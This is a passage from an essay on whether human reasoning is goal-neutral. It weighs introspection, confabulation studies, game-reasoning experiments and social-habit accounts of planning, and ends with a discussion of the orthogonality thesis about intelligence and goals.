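Suppose the shopper says, "I remembered the frozen food, so I moved the trip to the evening, because I wanted to get it home before it melted. That's how I plan everything." She makes four claims, and the evidence about confabulation applies to some more than others.

She says she thought about the frozen food. None of the main experiments gives much reason to doubt that she did, and even Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a great deal about what passes through their minds.

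She also claims that the thought made her move the trip. She could be wrong about this, just as Maier's participants were wrong about what gave them the idea of the pendulum. Perhaps she always shops in the evening and thought of the frozen food only after she had settled on the time.

Her third claim is that she was trying to keep the food frozen, but she may have wanted to avoid a neighbour who shops in the morning. The split-brain patient who got up on a hidden command and said he was going to get a Coke may also have been wrong about his goal. People choosing between homes, however, usually knew what they had cared about.

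The fourth claim is that the same machinery serves all her goals. None of the experiments tested such reports. The researchers did not ask anyone to do two very different tasks and say whether they had used the same ability for both, and they had no independent measure to check such an answer.

The closest thing they tested was whether people know how they make a choice. Morris and colleagues found that people were more accurate about what they had weighed than about how they had turned it into a choice. The fourth claim is much more like the second kind of report, and may be even harder to get right. A woman may know that she chose between two homes by adding up their scores without knowing whether the same parts of her mind also add up the advantages of a chess move. Morris and colleagues doubt that people can introspect the low-level details of choosing, such as how support for each option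 builds up until one wins.

People know something about their methods, since they did better than chance and better than observers at identifying them. But Morris and colleagues infer that feeling insight into one's choices is separate from having it, so a person's confidence is not much help in judging whether their account is correct.

The fourth claim also requires a comparison between occasions, and two processes can feel alike but work differently, as when someone rings a company about a bill, a broken router and a new contract and speaks to the same receptionist each time, though three different departments handle the requests. Similar processes can also feel different. Texting and talking feel like different activities, but people who do both at once sometimes say a word they meant to type. One explanation, described in *Cognitive Control* (Badre, 2024), a review of research on how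 people direct their behaviour towards goals, is that both activities use the same pathway for words.

### What the feeling is worth

Evidence of confabulation removes support for the conclusion of the argument from felt reasoning, but it does not show that the conclusion is false. Similarly, if a witness says a car was red and we then learn that she was asleep, we should stop relying on her statement, but we should not conclude that the car was blue.

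An example with invented numbers shows how much introspection might still support the goal-neutral view. Suppose Maria thinks human reasoning is equally likely to be one goal-neutral ability or a collection of separate habits. She then notices that her own reasoning feels like one ability.

If people can observe their own machinery, this feeling should be common if there is one ability and rare if there is a patchwork. Say the chances of having it are 90% and 10%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Maria should now give to a single ability is

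(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

But suppose the feeling comes from something that makes up explanations, like Gazzaniga's interpreter. It has no view of the machinery and would describe a patchwork as one ability too. If the chance of the feeling is still 90% with a single ability but now 80% with a patchwork, the probability is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53

The feeling has barely changed Maria's mind. If she had started out thinking a single ability was only 20% likely, the same calculation would have raised this to 22%, so the feeling doesn't count in favour of a patchwork either.

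If Maria thinks there is only a one in five chance that people observe their machinery, the chance of the feeling given a patchwork is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 66%. Starting from even odds again, she should end up at about 58%.

These results depend heavily on the 80% figure. A patchwork would plausibly often feel like one ability, because the shopper talks to herself in the same voice whatever she is planning, remembers all of it as her own doing, and calls all of it "planning". But nobody has measured how a patchwork would feel. Someone who expected it to feel disjointed might choose 40% instead, and the feeling would then raise the probability from 50% to 69%. That choice would rely on an assumption about patchwork minds that introspection can't confirm unless we already know which kind of mind we have.

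### People reach goals that others give them

A defender of goal-neutral reasoning can reply that people feel able to pursue many goals and also often achieve new ones that others give them. This is a much better argument, but it relies on observable behaviour, so it replaces the argument from introspection instead of defending it.

In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how more than 1,000 people reasoned about 121 board games, nearly all new to them. Players took turns placing pieces on a grid, as in tic-tac-toe, but the boards and rules varied. In some games, completing a line meant losing. A player with only a habit of making lines would do badly at those games, while one who could take in a new goal would start avoiding lines straight away.

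People's judgments of new games were far from random even before they had played them. In one study, 238 participants read the rules, looked at an empty board and predicted how likely each game was to end in a draw and, if it did not, how likely the first player was to win. Collins and colleagues compared these predictions with those of a simple computer model. At each turn, the model looks one move ahead and scores each move by how much it would help its own goal and block its opponent's. It usually picks one of the better moves, but not always the best. It judges a new game by playing about six simulated games against itself.

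The simple model accounted for 81% of the variation between games in people's average predictions, which was about as much as any model could explain given the noise in their answers. A model that made random moves accounted for 47%, and one that looked about five moves ahead, as an expert might, accounted for 65%. The simple model also generally matched beginners' moves.

This is good evidence that something in people's reasoning can take in a new goal, because the model evaluates moves in the same general way in every game and gets the goal from the rules. But a different process could produce similar predictions. The games also had much in common, so a person might have one flexible procedure for placing pieces on grids and a different one for planning parties. And looking one move ahead is much simpler than the planning the shopper thinks she does.

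People can also follow new instructions without practice, for example when they use a machine for the first time. *Rapid instructed task learning* points out that they cannot be relying on memories of following those instructions before. However, researchers have mostly shown this ability with simple tasks that combine a few familiar elements in a new way.

Badre describes two accounts of how people manage such flexibility. In the first, people assemble tasks from reusable parts, so making coffee and making tea might both include filling something with water. In the second, each task in its context has its own integrated representation. People often treat new human behaviour as evidence of reusable parts, but Badre warns that this reasoning can become circular and looks to controlled experiments instead.

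In one such experiment, people responded correctly the first time they met a new combination of rules, stimuli and responses. A program trained to recognize parts of the task from activity in the prefrontal cortex could do so in both familiar and new combinations. A study of macaques also found that tasks with a part in common produced shared patterns of brain activity. Such evidence could support the fourth claim, and the researchers obtained it without needing anyone to describe their own reasoning.

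It supports only a modest version of the claim, though. A mind might reuse many parts across goals without using one planner for everything. It might still need to combine those parts differently for each goal, and add a few special parts for chess or for dealing with people. Goal-neutrality would then be a matter of degree.

### Could someone swap a person's goal?

In the comments on johnswentworth's earlier essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah asked whether we could easily redirect an adult's planning to a new goal if we fully understood that person's brain and could edit it. Shah expected that we couldn't. johnswentworth thought we basically could, since people already redirect themselves when they get a new task, although someone with a permanently fixed goal would be very unlike a normal human.

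He added that most people "mostly just operate out of cache", meaning they reuse solutions they already have. This makes the feeling of general ability harder to interpret. The shopper might work out a party from scratch or repeat last year's with a different cake, and she could easily call both planning.

Another commenter on the essay used the chess program Stockfish to show why redirecting a planner could be difficult. Stockfish searches through possible moves, and in principle it could search for a way to have as many pawns as possible instead of a way to win. But it is fast and strong partly because it has shortcuts for judging who is winning and stored solutions for the end of the game, which would be useless for collecting pawns. If people's planning is like this, we could give them any goal, but they would be much better at pursuing some goals than others. The commenter suggested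 that humans are much better at pursuing status than at making large cubes of iron.

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, another online essay, takes a stronger view than johnswentworth's. It argues that general intelligence is a distinct capability that something either has or lacks, and that it is "retargetable towards arbitrary objectives". The essay bases this on what people can do. They can learn to think about subatomic particles, markets and stories, which follow quite different rules, and they can use pen and paper to deal with systems too complicated to keep in mind. One commenter replied that abilities such as mathematics, planning and strategic games had once seemed to require a general core, but that engineers had turned out to be able to build them separately.

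The impressive range of human understanding does not show that a single mechanism is responsible, because a large enough collection of mechanisms might cover the same range, especially if people can combine them. The commenter's point is not decisive either, because a machine can do something differently from a person.

### Reasoning out loud

Some reasoning takes place in steps that people can report as they go. In *An N=1 observational study on interpretability of Natural General Intelligence (NGI)*, for example, one writer recorded themselves talking through a new visual puzzle while trying to solve it. If the shopper talked through her three plans as she made them, a listener might hear her use problem relaxation each time.

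Such recordings would be better evidence than her memory of the day. Ericsson and Simon's work suggests that people can report what they are attending to, and researchers could check whether the steps she mentioned fitted what she did next. If they compared all three recordings and found the same pattern, that would be some evidence for a common procedure. The shopper's impression that it was all one ability would add little to that evidence.

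The recordings would not show where each thought came from, though. The thought of attacking the queen might come from a store of chess positions that she uses only for chess. Two plans can have the same spoken steps in the same order even if different processes produced them.

Morris and colleagues suggest studying what people know while they are choosing by having them think aloud. We could learn more about the second and third claims this way. To test the fourth, we would still need a way to tell whether the processes behind the steps were the same.

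### Is making up reasons a general ability?

Confabulation might itself be evidence of general intelligence. A split-brain patient who saw his hand pointing to a shovel immediately explained that it was for cleaning out a chicken shed. In the study by Strandberg and colleagues, people who didn't notice that their answers to political questions had been altered could explain why they held a view they had just rejected. People seem able to give a reason for almost any action or opinion, which is similar to producing a plan for a given goal.

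Explaining a choice is similar to planning an action. To explain why someone might want a shovel, you need to know what people use shovels for, and you would use the same knowledge to plan how to clean a shed.

But this is again evidence from behaviour. It suggests that people have a flexible ability to explain, which might be separate from their ability to plan. Many of the explanations were also easy to find because the political arguments were familiar. It would be more impressive if people could quickly justify actions that had no familiar purpose.

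Even if people could find a sensible explanation for any choice, their explanations would not necessarily be true. Their feeling of having a single reasoning ability would also be weaker evidence that they have one, because they could explain their choices sensibly even if those choices came from a patchwork of separate habits.

### Planning as a set of learned social habits

Some people look inward and do not find a general planner. *Social agency*, an essay written in 2023 and posted in 2026, argues that long-term planning is a collection of separate behaviours that people learn from each other. In one of its examples, a student near the end of high school starts looking at colleges. The student may be doing this because it is normal at that age, even though it looks like planning for the future.

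The essay attributes the appearance of general planning to cultural selection. People whose behavior happened to achieve goals gained success and status, so others copied them. After thousands of years of this, people have many habits that look as if someone had worked them out. A company founder, for example, takes on a role that already includes working hard, asking for help and telling a story about their goals.

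In another example, the researcher Steven Byrnes imagined ordering a cake in advance. *Social agency* questions how a brain could learn from experience that ordering leads to cake when the reward arrives a week later. It suggests that Byrnes had picked up from other people the habit of ordering food ahead. Its author also likes cake but had never thought of ordering one a week early.

This example shows that people get many of their options from others, but not that they lack a general way of combining them. Once someone has told you that a bakery takes orders, you can use that fact for a birthday, an apology or a prank. The delay matters less if you can learn about the bakery from a conversation and work out the rest. It is also hard to see how Benito could have found housing for thirteen people at two days' notice by following a ready-made habit, although he could have combined several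 smaller ones, such as asking friends and ringing hotels.

One reader objected that a person alone in a room with a pack of cards and the rules of solitaire would surely get better at the game. The author agreed, but thought people could learn alone only when they quickly see the results of their actions. This distinction is reasonable, and researchers could test it by giving people long-term goals for which their culture has no usual plan.

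The essay also appeals to introspection. Its author writes, "I don't feel myself (algorithmically) planning ahead", and reports finding only simple patterns triggered by whatever came to mind. This report has the same weakness as the shopper's feeling. If people can't observe the process that produces their plans, they won't notice a general planner even if they have one, so neither report is much evidence.

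*Social agency* does not rule out general intelligence. It allows that people can imagine a dream job, work backwards from it and build something like general planning out of social habits. In a footnote, it says that human intelligence is probably general, but treats this as a separate question. A habit that people learn from others can also be goal-neutral. For example, children learn long division at school and can use it on numbers that no teacher has shown them. "Deal with the tightest constraint first" could be a social habit and still help with almost any plan.

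### The orthogonality thesis

Discussions of AI often include a claim that sounds like goal-neutrality. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls it the orthogonality thesis and states it as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws the practical consequence that training a very capable AI system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

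The thesis is about which agents are possible, while goal-neutrality is about how one agent's machinery works, so the thesis could be true even if nobody's reasoning were goal-neutral. For example, one machine might have a brilliant planner that worked only for making paperclips, and another might have one that worked only for counting grains of sand. Intelligence and goals would vary independently between the machines, but neither planner would work if the machines swapped goals.

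Goal-neutral human reasoning would give the thesis some support, because we could imagine a person keeping the same abilities but using them for different goals. But Bostrom does not argue from what human reasoning feels like. He begins by warning against assuming that artificial minds would resemble ours, since human minds occupy a small part of the range of possible minds. He then says that an intelligent search for plans can serve any goal, with some exceptions. For example, a very simple system might have no room for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

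Bostrom also considers David Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, an agent that became more intelligent would not have to adopt particular goals just because its beliefs were truer. But Bostrom points out that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong, because an agent might have a desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs moved it to do.

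*General purpose intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis without appealing to introspection. It first argues that extremely intelligent agents with almost any goal could exist, including theoretical agents that would be impractical to build. It then argues that if people can build an AI as intelligent as a human, they can build one with any of a very wide range of goals.

Other objections to the thesis do not depend on how reasoning feels. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that an intelligence without values would face the frame problem. In the real world, so many things interact that no physical system could work through all the possible outcomes, and an intelligence needs values to focus on what is relevant. Evolution has given living things values such as a dislike of bitter berries, so an animal does not have to be poisoned to learn which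 ones to avoid. Heylighen thinks that AI systems trained on human writing absorb human values along with human knowledge, and that the thesis therefore does not apply to them.

The objection is serious for an agent that has to calculate everything from a bare goal. But shortcuts could reduce the problem, and if johnswentworth is right, many of them depend on the surroundings and would help with a wide range of goals. It is less clear how much they would help with a goal very unlike any human one. Even if an agent needs values to decide what is relevant, it doesn't follow that they must be human values, since someone who cared only about paperclips would also find some things more relevant than others.
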